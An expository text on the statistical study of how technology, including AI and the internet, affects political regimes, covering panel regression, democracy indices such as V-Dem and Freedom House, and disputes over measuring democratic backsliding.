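# What cross-national statistics can reveal about technology's effect on political regimes

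## What a comparison of countries can and cannot show

Political scientists compare countries statistically to learn why some become democracies, some stay democratic and others fall under authoritarian rule. They first examined slow, general causes such as income, education, oil and colonial history. Later researchers added communication technology and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI), which governments can use to watch citizens, filter what they read and target propaganda at them. A typical study compares a democracy index, a numerical score of how democratic a country is in a given year, with a measure of how much of the technology the country has.

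People draw three claims from such studies and often treat them as one. The first is descriptive, that countries with more AI are less democratic. The second is causal, that AI made particular countries less democratic than they would otherwise have been. The third is a forecast that more AI will raise the rate at which democracies break down.

Describing how democracy varies with AI exposure (how much AI a country develops, buys or uses) requires the least evidence. A researcher has to measure both in the same year, for a fair spread of countries, and calculate the correlation. Claiming that AI made a country less democratic requires an estimate of how democratic that country would have been without the AI, which nobody can observe. In practice, researchers look for similar countries that adopted the technology later or not at all, and check that the decline came after the adoption. If the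 claim is about a particular country, they also have to trace what its government did with its AI systems, because an average over 150 countries does not show what happened in any one of them. Forecasting requires a causal effect, a reason to expect the same effect from future AI in other countries, a projection of how AI will spread, and the base rate, which is how often democracies have broken down per country per year. Breakdowns are rare, so even the base rate is uncertain.

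Any of these claims can be true while another is false. If autocrats buy more AI than elected governments do, the descriptive claim is true even if AI has changed no regime. If AI has damaged a few democracies that started near the top of the scale, the causal claim is true, but the descriptive claim may still be false because those countries could remain more democratic than most. AI might also lower every country's score slightly without making any of them an autocracy.

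### Terms

A regime is the set of rules, written or unwritten, by which people gain and hold power in a state. Spain had an authoritarian regime under Francisco Franco and has had a democratic one since the late 1970s. Regime change is a move from democracy to autocracy or the reverse, and where the line falls depends on the dataset. *Economic Development and Democracy* (Treisman 2020) uses five criteria for democracy, including a score of 6 or more on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to +10, and at least minimally competitive elections. Democratic breakdown is regime change from democracy to autocracy, as when army officers seized power in Greece in 1967. Backsliding is a loss of democratic quality, whether or not it ends in breakdown. Hungary in the 2010s is the usual example. Viktor Orbán's government rewrote the electoral rules and increased its control over the media while opposition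 parties continued to contest elections.

A country-year panel is a dataset with one row for each country in each year. "Chile, 1973" is one row and "Chile, 1974" is the next, each with a democracy score, an income figure and any other data the researcher has collected.

A confounder is a third factor that influences both the technology and the regime and so produces a misleading association. Oil can be one because its revenue pays for expensive technology and, as Treisman notes, may also let rulers buy off citizens with cheap petrol and state jobs. A researcher who ignored oil might credit the technology with keeping a Gulf monarchy in power.

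A mediator is a factor through which the technology affects the regime. Suppose police use face recognition to arrest protest organisers, the protests stop, and a ruler who would have fallen survives. The mediator here is protest. Researchers should adjust for oil but not for protest, because comparing only countries with equal amounts of protest would leave out the effect the technology has by reducing protest.

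Reverse causation means that the regime, or a change in it, causes the adoption of the technology. For example, a junta might take power and then order surveillance cameras. A table that records only which countries have cameras and which have juntas would look the same if the cameras had helped the juntas take power.

### The basic equation

Researchers usually write the relation between technology and democracy in a panel like this:

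democracy(i,t) = country effect(i) + year effect(t) + b × technology(i,t) + controls(i,t) + error(i,t)

The letter i stands for a country and t for a year. The terms are as follows.

- **democracy(i,t)** is the country's score on a democracy index in that year. Scores contain errors of their own.
- **country effect(i)** is a separate constant for each country. It takes up everything about the country that does not change during the study, such as its geography or colonial past. With these country fixed effects in the equation, researchers compare each country only with itself over time.
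- **year effect(t)** is a constant for each year, shared by all countries. It takes up whatever moved all of them alike, such as a worldwide recession, but not events that hit some countries harder than others.
- **technology(i,t)** is the amount of the technology in that country and year, and **b** is the number the researcher wants: how far the score moves when technology rises by one unit and the other terms stay put.
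- **controls(i,t)** are measured factors that change over time, such as income or population, each with its own coefficient.
- **error(i,t)** is everything left over. The estimate of b is a causal effect only if nothing in this remainder moves together with technology.

The meaning of b depends on which constants the equation includes. Kropko and Kubinec (2020), in *Interpretation and identification of within-unit and cross-sectional variation in panel data models*, explain this with income and democracy. With year effects alone, b measures how much more democratic richer countries are than poorer ones at a given time. With country effects alone, it measures how a country's democracy changes as that country grows richer. With both, researchers compare each country's departure from its own average with other countries' departures from theirs. Kropko and Kubinec think the resulting number mixes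 the first two comparisons so thoroughly that most researchers misread it, and they recommend using one set of effects at a time. But without year effects, worldwide trends can again affect the estimate.

Interpreting b as a causal effect requires further assumptions. Comparisons of change assume "parallel trends", which de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, define as the condition that both groups would have changed alike without the treatment. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether adopters and non-adopters were already changing differently before adoption. The equation also has a single b for all countries, which assumes that the technology has the same effect everywhere. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille think this second assumption rarely holds even roughly.

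### An invented example

Take four imaginary countries in two periods. Technology runs from 0 to 100 and democracy from 0 to 1.

| Country | Technology, period 1 | Technology, period 2 | Change | Democracy, period 1 | Democracy, period 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | +10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| B | 20 | 40 | +20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 60 | +10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
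| D | 60 | 80 | +20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

Across countries, technology and democracy are very strongly negatively correlated, at −0.999 in the first period and −0.95 in the second. With year effects alone, b is about −0.012, so a country with 40 points more technology scores lower on democracy by nearly half the scale.

Now look at the changes. Technology grew by 10 points in A and C, where democracy fell by 0.05 on average. It grew by 20 points in B and D, where democracy also fell by 0.05 on average. Faster growth in technology went with no extra loss of democracy, and with country and year effects both in the equation b is exactly zero. (With only two periods the combined estimate has a plain meaning: it asks whether countries whose technology grew more than average also lost more democracy than average.)

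With country effects but no year effects, b is −0.003, because technology rose everywhere while democracy happened to decline. Any technology that spreads worldwide while democracy is declining will show a negative association in this kind of model, whatever its real effect.

The table would result if C and D had inherited large security ministries from old dictatorships, and those ministries both harassed the opposition and bought a lot of equipment. The country effects correctly remove that inheritance, but they would also remove a real effect that was complete before period 1. If D's first 60 points of technology had lowered its score from 0.80 to 0.30 in earlier years, the table would look the same and b would still be zero. An estimate of zero under country effects therefore applies only to changes within the years studied, and with four countries it could easily miss a moderate effect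 even in those years.

### Income and democracy

One of the best-known correlations in political science is that rich countries tend to be democratic. "Modernization theory", which goes back to the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset in 1959, holds that economic development helps make them so. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues asked whether a country becomes more democratic as it becomes richer. They compared the United States with Colombia. The United States is richer and more democratic, but that does not show whether Colombia will democratise as its income grows.

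Their main panel covers 150 countries at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000, with 945 observations. The outcome is the Political Rights Index of Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries each year, rescaled from 0 to 1. The equation is the one above, with technology replaced by the logarithm of income per head five years earlier. It also includes the country's previous democracy score, because scores persist. Corvalan (2025), in *A Political Economy Definition of the Middle Class*, calls this the standard approach to democracy in country-year panels.

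Without country effects, the income coefficient is 0.072, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty from chance) of 0.010. The relationship is statistically very strong but small. A 10 percent rise in income is associated with a rise of about 0.007 in the democracy score, or 0.024 once the increase has carried over into later periods. The gap between the United States and Colombia is 0.5. With country effects, the coefficient drops to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035. On the Polity index, adding country effects lowers the coefficient from 0.053 to −0.006.

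Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the estimate of 0.010 is fairly precise, but two standard errors either side of it give a range from −0.060 to 0.080, which still includes the original 0.072. The version without the previous democracy score is more informative. Its coefficient falls from 0.233 to 0.054, with a standard error of 0.046, so the range extends only to about 0.15 and clearly excludes the cross-country figure of 0.233.

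Country effects do not correct for reverse causation, which is a real concern here because democracy may itself raise income. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025) describes a later study by Acemoglu and others, of 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, which found that democratisation raises income in the long run. That result is disputed. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) re-analyses 148 countries from the same data with other methods and finds similar immediate effects, but they are no longer statistically significant. In the 2008 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that if democracy raises income, the income coefficient should come out too high, so an estimate near zero would, if anything, overstate the support for modernization theory. They also used instrumental variables, which are factors that shift a country's income but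 should affect its politics only through income. Past savings rates gave a coefficient of −0.035 and the incomes of trading partners gave −0.213, neither distinguishable from zero. They concede that neither instrument is perfect.

Their explanation for why rich countries are democratic is that societies took different paths at certain junctures over the past 500 years, especially during European colonisation, and that some of those paths led to both prosperity and democracy. History would then confound the relationship between income and democracy.

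In the most substantial reply, *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, Treisman (2014) ran the same equation on the Polity index and again found no significant effect of income for 1960 to 2000, whether he used observations from every year or every 20 years. He then extended the data to 1820–2008 and, for each interval, kept only the countries that began it as non-democracies, because what starts a democracy may differ from what sustains one and a country with a perfect score cannot rise further. The income coefficient was still about zero in yearly data (0.002), but it was 0.13 at ten-year intervals and 0.22 at twenty-year intervals, both statistically significant.

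Treisman argues that development builds up pressure that takes effect only when the ruler goes. Income per head quadrupled under Franco while the regime stayed a dictatorship, and Spain democratised within a few years of his death. Treisman lists 21 dictators under whom income passed $6,000 a head. In 16 cases the country liberalised in the decade after the dictator left, and the average gain across all 21 was 8.1 points on the Polity scale, compared with 1.1 for non-democracies generally.

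The 2008 calculation could still be right despite Treisman's result. Acemoglu and colleagues also tried ten-year and twenty-year intervals and found no effect in the postwar decades, so Treisman's result depends on the earlier history, the restriction to non-democracies, or both. But it does show that a null result can depend heavily on the interval measured. In Treisman's later review, a tenfold difference in income raises an autocracy's chance of adopting competitive elections within one year by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and its chance of doing so within twenty years by 69 points. The twenty-year figure is only 23 points when the threshold is "liberal democracy". If AI affects regimes with a similar delay, for instance by changing the outcome of a succession, a panel covering ten years of adoption would probably miss the effect.

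A null result can also be an average of opposite effects. In *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012) used the 2008 data but estimated the effect of income separately for former colonies and countries that had never been colonised. The effect was negative in the former colonies and positive in the other countries, so the overall estimate of zero described neither group. AI might similarly have one effect where courts and newspapers are independent and another where they are not, and a single b would hide the difference.

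Measurement is the remaining difficulty. Country and year effects strip out most of the real variation in a slow-moving quantity such as income, while random errors in measuring it largely stay behind and pull the coefficient towards zero. Acemoglu and colleagues mention the danger in a footnote. Rosenberg (2026), in *Reliable Panel Regression*, gives a formula for the share of a true coefficient that survives:

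surviving share = (reliability − variation removed) / (1 − variation removed)

Reliability here is the fraction of the variation in a measure that is real and not error. Rosenberg puts it at 0.97 for income in Treisman's data. Country and year effects together remove 96 percent of the variation, leaving 4 percent, of which 3 points are error. Only a quarter of the remaining variation is therefore real (0.01 / 0.04), and a true effect of 0.4 would appear as 0.1. This calculation is sensitive to the reliability estimate, since a reliability of 0.98 would double the real share. It also assumes that errors are random and unrelated to politics. The correction overturned a null result in only one of the six published results that Rosenberg re-examined. Measures of AI exposure are newer and cruder than national income accounts, so a coefficient near zero on AI is weak evidence of no effect until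 someone has estimated how reliable the measure is.

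## How democracy is scored, and how far the scores can be trusted

Studies of technology and regimes depend on democracy scores. To produce these scores, people decide what democracy consists of, find out what happened in each country and convert the findings into a number. Some components of the scores are observable indicators, which can be recorded with little judgement, such as whether the incumbent lost an election. Others are expert-coded indicators, such as how far journalists censor themselves. The largest collection of both comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden.

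### How V-Dem turns ratings into a score

V-Dem sends country specialists, most of them academics, multiple-choice questions about one country's politics. One question asks how free a national election was from violence between civilians, on a scale from 0 (widespread violence with many deaths or refugees) to 4 (no violence). The project tries to find at least five specialists for every question, at least three of them nationals or permanent residents of the country. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project now averages 5.1 specialists for each country and questionnaire. The specialists work alone and state how confident they are in each rating.

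V-Dem combines the ratings with an item response model, a technique from educational testing, because a simple average would ignore the fact that one specialist's 2 may be another's 1. The model assumes that the peacefulness of elections lies on a continuous line. Each specialist sees a country's position on the line with some error, and converts it to a number from 0 to 4 using personal cut-off points. A strict specialist has higher cut-offs, and so may give the same election a lower score. The model uses the pattern of agreement and disagreement among specialists to estimate every country's position in every year, along with each specialist's cut-offs and reliability, and it gives less weight to unreliable specialists.

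This works well for specialists who rate the same country but less well between countries, because most specialists know only one. If everyone rating Norway were strict and everyone rating Peru lenient, V-Dem could not tell from their ratings. It therefore asks some specialists to rate a second country, which about 12 percent have done, and invites all of them to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries. Someone who rates the imaginary countries harshly is probably rating the real one harshly too.

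Each estimate comes with an interval that has a 68 percent chance of containing the true value, given the model. The interval is wide where specialists disagree or where few of them answered.

V-Dem then combines dozens of indicators into indices. Its Electoral Democracy Index has five components, each between 0 and 1: elected officials (O), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (X). The formula is:

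electoral index = ½ × (O × C × A × S × X) + ½ × (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)

The product treats every component as necessary, since universal suffrage means little if the election is rigged. The weighted average lets strength in one component make up for weakness in another. V-Dem's team thinks both views of democracy are defensible and gives them equal weight.

Under this formula, the same decline in freedom of expression lowers the index more in a more democratic country, which matters for studies of technology. A country that scores 0.8 on all five components has an index of 0.56. If its score for freedom of expression drops to 0.6, the index falls by 0.066. In a country that scores 0.4 on all five, the same drop of 0.2 lowers the index by 0.028, less than half as much.

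The Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. If P is the electoral index and L the score for these liberal features, then:

liberal index = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and perfect liberal institutions would score 0.5 overall.

### Freedom House, Polity and the EIU

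Freedom House has scored countries since 1972. Its analysts score each country on a fixed list of questions about political rights and civil liberties, for a maximum total of 100 points. They meet to agree on the scores, so Freedom House, unlike V-Dem, publishes no separate ratings from which to estimate how much they disagreed. Polity grades how leaders gain office, what constrains them and how open political competition is, and gives little attention to civil liberties. Its general series ends in 2018. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research business owned by the publisher of *The Economist*, averages scores on 60 questions to rate countries from 0 to 10. It covers political culture and participation as well as institutions, and takes some of its answers from opinion surveys.

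Across all countries the indices agree fairly well. Coppedge and colleagues report that V-Dem's electoral index correlates at 0.85 with Polity and 0.90 with Freedom House's political rights score. Most of that agreement comes from large, stable differences, such as the one between Denmark and North Korea. Country fixed effects remove exactly those differences, so a panel study depends on whether the indices agree about changes. For the United States they often do not, as figures compiled by Pew Research Center show:

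| Year | Freedom House (0–100) | V-Dem liberal index (0–1) | EIU (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 94 | 0.85 | 8.18 |
| 2016 | 89 | 0.83 | 7.98 |
| 2020 | 83 | 0.73 | 7.92 |
| 2024 | 84 | 0.75 | 7.85 |
| 2025 | 81 | 0.57 | 7.65 |

Between 2024 and 2025 the United States' score fell by 18 percent of the scale on V-Dem's index, 3 percent on Freedom House's and 2 percent on the EIU's. A researcher estimating the effect of some cause on American democracy in that year would get an estimate six to nine times larger from V-Dem's index than from the other two.

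Polity recorded the biggest fall in the earlier period. It lowered the United States from 10 to 8 after the 2016 election, to 7 in 2019 and to 5 in 2020. The 2020 score is below 6, Treisman's threshold for democracy. It is also lower than the country's score before women could vote, which Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, consider implausible on its face.

### V-Dem's findings for 2025

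V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, with 74 percent of the world's population living in autocracies. The average country's liberal score is 10 percent below its 2012 peak of 0.41 and back at its 1995 level. Weighted by population, the average is 30 percent below its 2003 peak and back at its 1978 level. The weighted average depends heavily on a few very large countries, especially India. Nord and colleagues prefer it because they want to measure how much democracy the average person experiences. The unweighted average is usually better for studying the causes of regime change, since each country is one case.

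Compared with 2015, 48 countries have a significantly and substantially lower liberal score and 15 have a higher one. Freedom of expression has declined most, worsening in 44 countries and improving in 11.

The count of 87 democracies is uncertain. Thirteen of them lie just above the line between democracy and autocracy, and eight other countries lie just below it, so the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

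V-Dem's liberal index for the United States fell by 0.18, from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, with a 68 percent interval of 0.51 to 0.62 for the 2025 score. The electoral index fell from 0.84 to 0.74. Of 25,464 country-years since 1789, only 36 had a larger one-year drop on the liberal index, and the largest was the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion. Much of the American drop in the liberal index came from the component for legislative constraints on the president, which fell from 0.86 to 0.61. The American scores for the quality of elections did not change because V-Dem rates elections only in years that have one, so the 2025 scores are still based on the 2024 election. The ratings for 2026, a midterm year, will be the first to reflect an election under the second Trump administration.

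Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators stand by the report's data but, in a commentary printed at the back, object to its "inflated language" and neglect of uncertainty. Between 2024 and 2025 the world average on the electoral index went from 0.485 to 0.483, and 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change on the liberal index. These figures are a fair correction to headlines about a single year, but they are much weaker evidence about the decade, because a country can lose ground slowly without any one year's loss being significant. Scores were lower than in 2015 in 48 countries, more than a quarter of the total.

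Their commentary also shows that the decline began with freedom of expression and association, and that coups in the Sahel and Myanmar have more recently added to it. The average quality of elections has stayed roughly flat among countries that still hold them.

### Do observable indicators show a decline?

Little and Meng ask whether the measured decline has happened at all. They reason that an incumbent who bans rivals, controls the media or packs the election commission generally does so to stay in power. If this were happening more often around the world, incumbents should be winning more often, which anyone can check by counting election results.

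Little and Meng find no such trend. The share of elections that the ruling party loses rose from 1980 to about 2000 and has had no clear direction since. Winners' vote shares in presidential elections and seat shares in legislatures have, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their permitted terms 234 times. They tried to evade the limit in 60 cases and succeeded in 34, with no trend over time. The evidence on the press is mixed: the number of journalists in jail has grown since about 2000, but murders of journalists have declined since about 2008. When Little and Meng combine the main electoral and constitutional indicators into one index, it keeps rising slowly after 2000, while the V-Dem and Freedom House averages dip.

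Little and Meng suggest that part of the difference comes from the specialists who code the data. News coverage of backsliding grew enormously in the 2010s, and coders who read it may have started to judge the same conduct more harshly. They argue that V-Dem's model cannot correct for this because it assumes that each coder's standards stay constant over time. The model can detect a coder who is stricter than the others, but if all of them become stricter together, the result looks like a real decline.

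The obvious objection is that modern autocrats use subtler methods that don't affect the observable indicators. Little and Meng reply that if those methods worked, incumbents would still win more often. This argument is good but not conclusive, because incumbents might have become less popular for other reasons, such as poor economic performance, and tilted elections in their own favor just enough to keep winning at the old rate. Little and Meng mention this possibility and say they know of no evidence for it. They accept that Hungary and Venezuela have backslid, and claim only that the evidence for a massive worldwide decline is weak, which is a more modest conclusion than some readers assume.

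Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues argue in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), a reply written largely by members of V-Dem, that the observable index is a poor measure of democracy. It correlates with V-Dem's electoral index at 0.56 among less democratic country-years but at only 0.16 among more democratic ones, where people worry most about backsliding. The second figure is low partly because any correlation shrinks when the cases are similar to one another, and a low correlation does not show which index is at fault. But the observable index would miss a good deal, because a healthy democracy with a popular government and a damaged one with an intimidated press can produce the same vote shares. It also still involves judgement, since somebody had to choose the indicators and decide how much each should count.

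*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) uses the observable facts more cleverly. The researchers trained a random forest (a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees) to predict the existing indices from 26 indicators, such as vote shares, turnover in office and the number of consecutive elections. The training data stopped before 2000, when few people were talking about backsliding. The model then predicted scores for 167 countries from 2000 to 2022. Those predictions approximate the scores that coders with twentieth-century standards would have given if they had known only the observable facts.

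V-Dem's electoral average peaked at 0.531 in 2012 and fell to 0.494 in 2022. The average predicted from observable facts kept rising until 2017, when it reached 0.553, and then slipped to 0.542 by 2022. Over the decade from 2012, the coders' average fell by 0.037 while the predicted average rose by 0.009. The gap is wider for Freedom House, whose average fell from 0.586 in 2005 to 0.526 in 2022 while the prediction rose from 0.607 to 0.641. Weitzel and colleagues point out that Freedom House reworded several questions around 2006 and increased its analysts from 14 to 23, so a change of method may explain some of its early decline.

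Weitzel and colleagues conclude that backsliding is real but started later and is smaller than the indices suggest. Their evidence that it is smaller is better than their evidence that it is real, because the predicted fall after 2017 lies within the margin of error. Their method also assumes that the old relation between observable facts and democracy still holds. If governments have learned to weaken courts and newspapers while keeping elections outwardly normal, the predictions will be too optimistic. V-Dem's scores are much lower than the predictions for countries including Hungary, India and Turkey, where many observers have described this pattern.

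The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Little and Meng's evidence mostly concerns elections, and V-Dem's experts also report that elections, where countries hold them, are on average about as clean as before. They disagree mainly about freedom of expression and association, for which there are hardly any good observable indicators. AI is likely to affect these freedoms first, if it affects any, because governments can use it to monitor and filter speech.

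### The coder experiment

V-Dem's researchers have tested the charge that their coders are biased. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) added a short voluntary survey to the 2024 round of coding, and 334 specialists completed it, roughly 20 percent of those taking part. Eighty-eight percent thought democracy had declined worldwide in the past decade, and 68 percent expected it to decline in the next. Those who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country.

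The causation behind that correlation could run in either direction, since someone who has watched democracy fail at home may assume it is failing elsewhere. Marquardt and colleagues therefore randomised the order of the questions. About half of the specialists first answered a question about democracy worldwide, then one about democracy in their own country and one about the quality of its restaurants. The other half answered the questions about their own country first. If thinking about global decline makes people judge their own country more harshly, the first group should give its democracy lower ratings. The restaurant question served as a check, because thinking about global democracy should not affect how people rate restaurants.

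The answers run from 0 (a substantial decline over the past decade) to 1 (a substantial improvement):

| Question | Own country first | World first | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in own country | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 | −0.11 to 0.02 |
| Restaurants in own country | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 |

The effect on restaurants is statistically significant, but the effect on democracy is not. Marquardt and colleagues infer from this that a reminder of global decline can worsen people's mood, but that specialists keep the mood out of judgements in their own field. That is possible, but the data do not establish it. Both estimates are negative, their intervals overlap for most of their length, and chance could easily account for the difference between them. The interval for democracy also includes a fall of 0.11, nearly half a step on the five-point answer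 scale. The reminder may have made answers to both questions slightly more pessimistic, with enough data to confirm only one of the effects.

Randomisation protects the comparison between the groups, so the low response rate matters more for applying the result to the other 80 percent. Little and Meng worry that the people willing to code at all may be those most alarmed about backsliding, and the same people could also be more likely to answer an optional extra survey. Marquardt and colleagues checked for self-selection and consider the risk limited.

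A more serious problem is that changing the order of questions can test only the effect of a reminder. The bias that Little and Meng describe would have built up over ten years of headlines, conferences and colleagues' papers. Both groups had lived through those years before they opened the survey, and seeing one question before another adds almost nothing to that exposure. The experiment is good evidence that coders' judgements do not depend on what they were thinking about a minute earlier, but weak evidence about a slow, shared change of standards. V-Dem could test for slow change more directly by having specialists rate the same imaginary countries again every few years, since any drift in those ratings would have to come from the raters.

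Marquardt and colleagues also compared the survey answers with the same specialists' ratings. For the indicators in the liberal index, they calculated how far each specialist's ratings of his or her country had moved between 2012 and 2023, as a share of the scale's full length. This change differed by 0.16 between the specialists most optimistic and most pessimistic about their own country, and by 0.09 between those most optimistic and most pessimistic about the world. Information about the country therefore seems to matter more than views about the world, as it should. In simulations based on these results, differences between countries and between indicators mattered far more than the specialists' general outlook.

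That is reassuring for any single country but less so for a world average, because differences between countries largely cancel out in an average and a shared bias does not. One step on the five-point question about the world is associated with a difference of about 0.02 in the ratings (a quarter of 0.09). The decline to be explained in V-Dem's world average is 0.037. The two numbers are on different scales and the first is only a correlation, but they show that even a slight shared bias would matter for the global trend.

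### Language models as coders

If a shared mood sways human experts' ratings of democracy, it might not sway a language model's. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, had two language models rate countries on V-Dem indicators. For many countries, the models' ratings were close to the experts'. Where they differed, one model's ratings were consistently too pessimistic and the other's consistently too generous. Averaging the two reduced the problem, but nobody could have known in advance which way either model would be biased.

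Language models therefore replace one unknown bias with another. Nor are they an independent check on the human coders, because they were trained largely on what people wrote, including the coverage that Little and Meng suspect of influencing the experts. Developers also replace their models every few months, and if a new model leans differently from the old one, every country's score in a panel study may jump in the year of the switch. A project that used language models would have to re-score all past years each time. Even then, training data about later events may influence the scores for earlier years. Venezuela's later history, for example, would be hard to keep out of a model's rating of the country in 1999.

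### What errors in the scores do to a study of technology

How much this matters depends on the kind of error in the scores. Random errors that are unrelated to the technology make b less precise but, unlike random errors in measuring the technology, do not pull it towards zero.

A study of the trade in surveillance AI gives an idea of the size of the problem. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, used both Polity scores and a measure of election quality from NELDA, a dataset of observable facts about elections. The two correlate at 0.348 across countries and at 0.178 within countries over time. Suppose that both measured the same thing equally well, with unrelated errors. The correlation between them would then equal their reliability, the share of the variation that is real. If technology explains only a small part of the variation in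 democracy, the confidence interval grows by this factor:

widening = 1 / √reliability

With a reliability of 0.178, the interval would be about 2.4 times as wide as with perfect scores, and a researcher would need 5.6 times as many observations to compensate. These figures overstate the problem, because Polity and NELDA measure partly different things and some of their disagreement is not error. Still, it is unsurprising when a result appears with one score and disappears with the other, and "no significant effect" may only reflect low statistical power.

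Random error does more damage when researchers divide the scores into two categories, democracy and autocracy. V-Dem moved Mauritius just below the line into autocracy in 2023 and back to democracy in 2025, so a dataset of regime changes would contain a democratic breakdown and a recovery within two years. Both may be real, but it is hard to be sure when a country is so near the line. Suppose 1 percent of democracies truly break down each year and coding errors add false breakdowns in another 0.5 percent. A technology that doubled the true rate would raise the recorded rate from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, so it would seem to increase the risk by two thirds instead of doubling it.

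Errors that move with the technology are more dangerous, because they bias the estimate itself:

estimated b = true b + change in coding error per unit of technology

Little and Meng suggest one way this could happen. The internet and mobile phones make abuses easier to record and broadcast, so specialists may see more of them even where governments behave no worse. Suppose the internet has no effect on democracy, but specialists lower a country's score by 0.005 for every extra 10 percent of its population that is online. A country that goes from 20 to 80 percent online will then lose 0.03, nearly as much as the whole fall in V-Dem's world average between 2012 and 2022. A larger sample would only make the false result look more certain. Surveillance could cause the opposite error. Where it is so effective that nobody dares to protest, there are few arrests to report, and a specialist might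 rate the country as freer than it is.

If coders' growing pessimism lowered every country's score by the same amount, year effects would absorb the change and b would be unaffected. The dispute over the global trend therefore matters less for a panel study than for a claim that the world is becoming less democratic. But year effects do not absorb all of the pessimism, because in V-Dem's formula the same harsher marks for freedom of expression lower a strong democracy's score by more than twice as many points as a weak one's. If the technology spreads faster in strong democracies, some of the coders' pessimism will appear as an effect of the technology.

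The scores can also lag behind events. V-Dem re-rates elections only when they take place, so a technology that damaged electoral competition this year might not affect that part of the score for another four or five years. A researcher who looked only one year ahead would miss the damage.

Finally, a democracy score may partly measure the technology being studied. An index that counts internet censorship will fall when a government installs filtering software, even if the software doesn't affect who governs. A negative coefficient on filtering software would then be true partly by definition. Freedom House asks whether people can speak about politics without fear of surveillance, so its scores are open to this problem in any study of surveillance AI. V-Dem's electoral index is less exposed, because none of the nine indicators that Nord and colleagues list for its freedom of expression component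 specifically concerns the internet, though a researcher could add V-Dem's separate data on digital censorship.

The simplest precaution is to drop the overlapping questions and estimate b again. If the effect disappears, the study has shown only that governments which buy censorship tools censor, not that the tools weakened any other part of democracy. Researchers can also use an outcome further from the technology, such as whether incumbents lose elections. This avoids the overlap and most of the coders' judgement, but misses damage that has not yet affected elections. V-Dem also publishes the full range of plausible values for each score, so researchers can repeat their analysis across that range instead of treating the best estimate as exact.

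## Country-level studies of the internet and democracy

The internet has one of the longest statistical records among technologies that might resemble AI in their political effects. Optimists in the 1990s expected it to spread democracy, while pessimists thought dictators would use it to watch and mislead their citizens. By the mid-2000s, researchers had about ten years of figures on the share of people online in each country, mostly from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Their first comparisons with democracy scores supported the optimists. Later studies with better designs found much less support, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

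### Early correlations

One of the earliest statistical studies, by Kedzie, used 1993 data on 144 countries. According to Stodden and Meier's *A Global Empirical Evaluation of New Communication Technology Use and Democratic Tendency*, Kedzie found that a country's connection to computer networks predicted democracy better than traditional factors such as economic development and education. But so few people were online in 1993 that the internet can hardly have made any country democratic. The correlation more likely reflects which kinds of country connected first.

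In *The Internet and Democracy*, Best and Wade (2009) extended the comparison to 1992–2002. They added together Freedom House's ratings for political rights and civil liberties to make a scale from 2 to 14, and controlled for region, income and social development. In an early version of the paper, a 25 percent increase in internet penetration (the share of people online) went with one extra point of democracy, a twelfth of the scale's range. In a later draft from 2006, summarised by Stodden and Meier, one extra point went with another 500 users per 1,000 people, or another $5,882 of income per head. If the first figure means 25 percentage points, the estimate halved between versions. The correlation grew stronger towards 2002, but some regions had no positive correlation.

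These are mostly comparisons between countries, because Freedom House's ratings rarely move. Stodden and Meier counted 193 countries between 2000 and 2006 and found no change in political rights in 105 of them and none in civil liberties in 86. (Meier later took his name off the study, explaining on his blog iRevolutions that he had played no part in its econometric analysis and could not improve it. The count does not depend on that analysis.)

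*The Democratic Effects of the Internet, 1994 to 2003* (Groshek, 2009) used Polity scores for 152 countries and controlled for income, television and radio ownership, school enrolment, urbanisation, political unrest and population. The coefficient on internet penetration was 1.80, with a standard error of 0.30. Penetration is in logarithms, so doubling the share of people online is associated with a Polity score about 1.2 points higher.

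Groshek calls these fixed effects models, but the effects are for regions, so the models don't remove stable differences between countries in the same region. His equation, as printed, also pairs each year's internet use with the previous year's democracy score. That order is better suited to testing whether democracy encourages internet use than whether internet use encourages democracy.

The size of the coefficient is another reason to doubt a causal reading. Average penetration rose from 1.15 percent in 1996 to 13.68 percent in 2003. If 1.80 were the effect of the internet, a country that made this move would gain about 4.5 Polity points:

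1.80 × ln(13.68 / 1.15) ≈ 4.5

The world average democracy score rose by only 0.56 points between 1994 and 2003. The coefficient probably describes mainly long-standing differences between countries, although something else might have been pushing scores down at the same time. Groshek gives a much smaller figure of 0.36 points for 2003 because he treats a 1 percent proportional increase, such as from 10 to 10.1 percent of the population, as if it were a whole percentage point.

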